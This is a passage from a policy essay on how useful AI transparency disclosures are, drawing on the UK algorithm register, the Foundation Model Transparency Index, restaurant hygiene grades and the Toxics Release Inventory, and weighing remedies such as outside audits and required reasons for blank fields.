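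A competing view is that filers are mostly willing to disclose, and that thin disclosures come from poor requirements. This view fits government registers best. An agency has no competitors and usually no product to sell, so it has less reason than a company to hide the details, although it may fear criticism. The registers had no field for much of the information that Das and Guha found missing. Das and colleagues take this view of Canada's register, and warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise" unless their design changes.

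Kuehnert and colleagues think the gap between what governments expect from the FactSheet and what vendors write comes from legal risk, competition and missing information, so a better template would not close it. Their interviews support this, since vendors described those pressures directly. But everyone in the study used the same form with the same open boxes, so the researchers could not see what vendors would have written on a stricter one. They suggest comparing the FactSheet with New York's bias audits, where the rules specify the calculation.

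The published audits allow a rough comparison between a precise disclosure rule and a looser one. Almost every audit in *Null Compliance* contained the required ratios, although one, for the property company Lendlease, gave none for race or ethnicity. The precise rule kept employers that filed from giving only general statements, but few filed. It therefore produced a small number of specific documents, while the looser EU rule has produced many vague ones.

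OpenAI's two training-data filings are the closest thing to a controlled test, and the EU one is more detailed. This favours the rival view, that the form determines how much companies disclose, but the EU can also impose far larger fines, which could explain part of the difference. Even on the EU's template, answers to the same questions ranged from a list of named sources to Microsoft's statement that it follows the law. The form sets the minimum a company must disclose, and willingness accounts for much of the variation above that.

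A better form should therefore help most where filers are willing to disclose, as many public bodies seem to be. A reluctant company that can no longer answer vaguely may instead claim that the rule does not apply to it, and in New York, outsiders cannot check that claim.

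## What has made disclosures more useful?

Few attempts to improve AI disclosures have figures from both before and after. California's inventory grew after closer questioning and bad press, and Australia's central register made agencies' statements easier to find. The UK's algorithm register and the Foundation Model Transparency Index have longer records, and both improved sharply in little more than a year. The cause is harder to identify because several things changed at once.

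### The UK register

The UK launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the form used for its register, in November 2021 and at first let each public body decide whether to publish. In February 2024, the government announced that departments would have to publish. The register held seven records by March 2024. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports that only eight of 32 organisations surveyed by the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, said they always or usually complied with the standard.

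| Date | Published records | What the government had recently done |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Announced the mandate and opened a new online repository |
| January 2025 | 33 | Published rules on which bodies and tools the mandate covers |
| May 2025 | 59 | Merged the two teams responsible and simplified the form |
| 2026 | 125 | Met its end-of-2025 deadline for departments |

The mandate is the most obvious cause, since organisations produced seven records in 28 months of voluntary filing and about 50 in the next 14 months. But Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that ministers' agreement was not enough to produce records, so the officials in charge drew up a plan for working with departments. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) says the team asked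 each organisation, starting with 17 large departments, to list its tools and write a record for each one the mandate covered.

Political pressure may have helped too. Ten of the 33 records in January 2025 came from local authorities, which the mandate does not cover. The records appeared two days before MPs questioned the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) about the register. The MPs' report, *Use of AI in Government* (Committee of Public Accounts, 2025), criticised slow progress and called for an update on departments' compliance within six months.

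Police forces offer a comparison, because they could use the same form but had no duty to file. DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request listed two police records in September 2024, although England and Wales have 43 territorial forces and every chief constable had signed a covenant on using AI. The comparison is weak because departments had not published many records by then either. Comparing the 17 departments in the first phase with the bodies that joined later would be better, but the published totals do not separate them.

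The totals also don't measure quality. The form improved in May 2025. It now separates the data developers used to build a model from the data a tool uses in operation. The Dutch standard still combines the two in one box. The new prompts also suit off-the-shelf tools better. Finding out whether the answers improved would require scoring records from the old and new forms against the same questions. The government has published no findings from its own evaluation of the records.

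In UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute cited government research in which only four in ten people trusted the government to be open about its use of data. There is no later figure to compare this with, and Parker thought it too early to judge the mandate.

A total also counts every record equally. One of the 59 covers the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer, and few people will want to contest a weather forecast. Another covers a tool that helps choose which MOT (annual car safety test) garages inspectors should visit. A garage owner who wonders why inspectors keep coming could use that record.

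### What the UK register leaves out

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting people. Even a tool that only sorts or scores cases can count. This is broader than the US inventory's test, under which an agency can remove the high-impact label if AI is not the principal basis for a decision. Whether software is in scope also depends on its use. A department that converts handwritten application forms into text must publish a record, because the software might misread some people's handwriting and harm their applications, but a department that uses the same software to digitise an archive does not have to.

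The mandate does not cover councils, police forces or bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies. Departments can also withhold anything they could refuse to release under that Act. The policy suggests that departments write a full record, imagine that someone requests it, and publish what they would release. In the rare case where a department could not confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing.

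More often, the policy recommends a vaguer answer, such as the type of data instead of the specific datasets. Readers cannot tell this from a lazy answer unless the department gives its reason. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* goes too far in describing the records that departments had published by the end of 2025 as "a full picture" of data and algorithms in central government services. The deadline did not cover tools identified after March 2025 or the public bodies attached to departments.

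The policy sets no penalty for failing to publish. In *Around the world in AI regulation*, written for the campaign group Public Law Project, Mia Leslie and Caroline Selman compared the rules in other countries. According to Peljto and colleagues, Leslie and Selman found that no country had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI. They recommended making publication of UK records a statutory duty.

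### Why the 2024 gains in company transparency did not last

The Transparency Index relies on public scores instead of a mandate. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers searched for information that ten AI developers had already published. Six months later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for earning a point, but this time the researchers asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did.

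| Edition | Who gathered the information | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Companies | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six | 13 | 41, on mostly new indicators |

In 2024 the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The rest of the rise may reflect the change in companies and models, or documents that the researchers had missed the first time.

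The clearest case is AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer whose score for the same model, Jurassic-2, rose from 25 to 75. The company had much of the missing information, or could get it, but had not published it. Another developer, Writer, disclosed that training its model took 1,024 chips, 74 days and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

Some gains were easier to make. The average score on data labour (the people who write and label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies stated that they used no outside workers. The other companies averaged 36%. OpenAI's overall score rose by one point because it explained that it could not reliably detect text written by GPT-4. The score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%.

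The process of submitting a report seems to have mattered more than the embarrassment of an earlier score. The eight companies with a 2023 score did about one point better in 2024 than the six newcomers, and the gap should have been much larger if the earlier scores had shamed companies into changing their habits. The newcomers had a slight advantage, since open developers tend to score higher and three of the six released their models openly, compared with three of the other eight. But all 14 companies went through the same process, in which researchers scored a draft, explained what was missing and discussed it by email and video for several weeks. The five companies that did not submit reports may have had more to hide, so the average score probably overstates the industry's transparency.

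By December 2025 most of the gain had disappeared. Part of the drop comes from the new indicators and the change in companies. Two of the three top scorers of 2024, Aleph Alpha and the group behind the open model StarCoder, were not in the 2025 edition, and the newcomers included xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last. But companies that stayed also lost points, with OpenAI losing 14 and Anthropic five. Wan and colleagues report that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

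A company that reports on one model has not committed to publishing the same facts about its successor. Once researchers stop asking, or the company stops answering, the information goes out of date. Some disclosures have also become riskier. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, so a company has good reason to be cautious about describing its training data to gain a few points.

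Disclosure also depends on how much a company benefits from it. The 2025 index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but benefit little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM was close to the average in 2024 and scored 95 in 2025. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, which suggests that demand from buyers can sustain improvements in disclosure that a score alone cannot.

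### Restaurant grades

Older disclosure policies outside AI have had much more time to show results. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the best-known success. In January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens, the county began giving each restaurant a letter grade based on its inspection score, from A for 90 points or more to C for 70 to 79. The requirement to display the grade card took effect on different dates in different cities within the county, so researchers could compare them.

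In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Restaurants with an A earned nearly 6% more than before, while those with a C earned about 1% less. Jin and Leslie argued that diners avoiding dirty restaurants could not explain the whole fall in illness, so restaurants must also have become cleaner.

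Daniel Ho, a legal scholar at Stanford, later challenged much of this in a 2012 study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection. New York had also shifted inspectors away from more hazardous kitchens to settle disputes over grades.

In 2019 Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the Los Angeles hospital data using more years and better records. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading, so the 20% fall is poor evidence that the grades made anyone healthier. The reanalysis concerned illness, so diners may still have responded to the cards.

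### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Congress passed the law in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The first figures became public in June 1989. The economist James Hamilton found that the companies covered lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

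For the chemicals and industries that the inventory covered throughout, reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000. But there are no comparable figures from before the inventory, so we don't know how fast releases were already falling. Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary reduction programme during the same period.

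Some of the reported decline may also not have been real. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the factories' reports with readings from the agency's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones. Unusual patterns of digits in the reported figures for lead and nitric acid also suggested that some factories were not estimating their emissions accurately. The share-price evidence is stronger because it compares companies with one another, but it shows only that companies cared about the numbers.

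### What AI disclosures lack

Neither policy proves that disclosure protects people. But each had features that make a disclosure easier to use, and most AI disclosures lack them.

| Feature | Restaurant grades | Toxics inventory | Most AI disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the result | A county inspector | The factory | The filer |
| Unit | One letter, from one checklist | Pounds of each chemical | Free text, or scores from differing tests |
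| How it reaches people | A card in the window | News reports and a public database | A web page that the reader has to find |
| Cost of a bad result | Lost customers | Bad press and a lower share price | Usually none |

The toxics inventory attracted attention without inspections or posted grades because journalists and investors could rank factories using a common unit, the pound. The unit was crude, since a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A count of wrongly flagged benefit claimants would also be crude, but newspapers could still use it to rank agencies.

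AI developers and agencies have no equivalent of the checklist that restaurant inspectors use, because experts still dispute how to measure a model's safety. Even with a checklist, restaurant grades in San Diego and New York were unreliable.

### Outside checks

Governments could make AI disclosures more like restaurant grades, which inspectors assign, by having someone other than the filer check them. New York City already requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, and some AI developers invite outside testers to examine models before release. Most entries in AI registers get no outside check.

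The strongest evidence for outside checks comes from tests of products. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2017 that face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some groups of people than others. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had gaps as large as the original three had in that test. This makes the public test a more convincing explanation for the improvement than general progress in the technology.

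Checking costs money and needs access to the system, which small agencies and their vendors may find hard to provide. A regulator could keep the cost down by checking a random sample. If one record in five contained a false answer, an inspector who could recognise false answers would have a 99% chance of finding at least one by checking 20 random records. The main objection is that an auditor paid by the filer has a reason to be lenient, and Ho's findings suggest that public inspectors can be unreliable too.

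### Registration before use

A government could forbid its agencies to use a system until they have registered it. The UK has tried a milder version. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department seeking approval for certain high-risk or closely controlled spending must explain how it will publish a record. If it says it won't publish one, it must give its reasons, but it does not automatically lose the money.

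The US went further by ordering agencies to have safeguards in place for high-impact AI by April 2026 or stop using it. Around that date, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in its empty safeguard fields, while the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two of its tools. The deadline may have prompted both changes, but only the Veterans Affairs change gave the public more information.

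Banning tools that lack a disclosure record causes delay, and the ban is hardest to enforce on a tool that people already depend on. The UK government uses one tool to pay energy rebates automatically to households that might not know to apply. If its record were missing, switching the tool off would hurt those households rather than the officials who failed to file the record. Refusing a tool is much less disruptive before the department has bought it, so it makes sense to check for a record when the department seeks spending approval. The main objection is that a stricter condition gives agencies more reason to claim that a tool is out of scope.

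### A reason for every blank

Registers could also require a reason wherever the filer leaves a field empty. The UK recommends that a department withholding an entire field write "EXEMPT" followed by its reason, which may be as short as "National security" or as long as a paragraph explaining how the information would help someone evade the tool. California published similar explanations for systems that agencies withdrew from its inventory, but not for agencies that answered "no".

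Requiring filers to explain each missing answer is the easiest remedy, since each reason takes a sentence or two. Filers may paste in the same phrase every time, but readers in the UK can test it. The exemptions there follow freedom of information law, so a campaigner can request the missing answer under that law and, if the department refuses, complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order its release. Campaigners can do the same for records that councils and police forces file voluntarily, because the law covers those bodies too.

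A rule about blank fields would not catch vague answers. The UK policy allows departments to generalise without marking that they have done so. A tick-box beside each field, for "shortened" or "complete", would show readers which answers had been generalised and would take almost no extra work.

### Separate layers for different readers

The UK form has a short first tier for the public and a longer second tier for specialists. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) judges the UK register easier to discover than China's filing system, where the public information is minimal and static. It also notes that China uses different forms for different kinds of algorithm, whereas the UK uses one for everything. Some researchers propose modular forms that would also vary with the system.

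Writing two versions takes longer, and staff have to update both when the tool changes. A more serious objection, raised by BritainThinks, is that few people will look for a record on a website. Participants in its study wanted public bodies to tell affected people directly. According to Computer Weekly, Sarah Munby, then DSIT's most senior official, told MPs that public bodies should be clear about where they have used AI in letters and emails. Letters about decisions the tool influenced could also include the first tier of the record or a link to it.

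### Fuller documents for regulators

Companies may write more in disclosures that competitors and claimants cannot read. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form based on this idea. The developer records details such as the model's size and design, how it was trained and on what data, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form marks each item for its intended reader: the AI Office, national regulators, or companies that build products on the model. Those companies receive their part, while regulators have to request theirs. Developers can publish any of it.

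Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they already gave business customers much more information than they published. The index awards no points for information shared privately, so it probably understates what a large buyer can learn and is of little use for judging what a regulator could learn.

There is little evidence yet that the form has improved disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they published more on matters such as usage policies. But more open companies may have been more willing to sign, and Meta, which scored low, declined.

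The regulator bears much of the cost, because it needs staff who can read the documents and secure systems to store them. The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator has read the documents. If the AI Office never requests a developer's form, the only benefit is whatever the developer learned by filling it in. A newspaper publisher gains nothing directly if it wants to know whether a model was trained on its articles.

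Regulators could partly answer this objection by publishing their conclusions from documents they keep private. The AI Office could list the developers whose forms it requested, the date of each request, and whether it found the answers complete. Diners similarly rely on a restaurant's posted grade without reading the inspector's notes.
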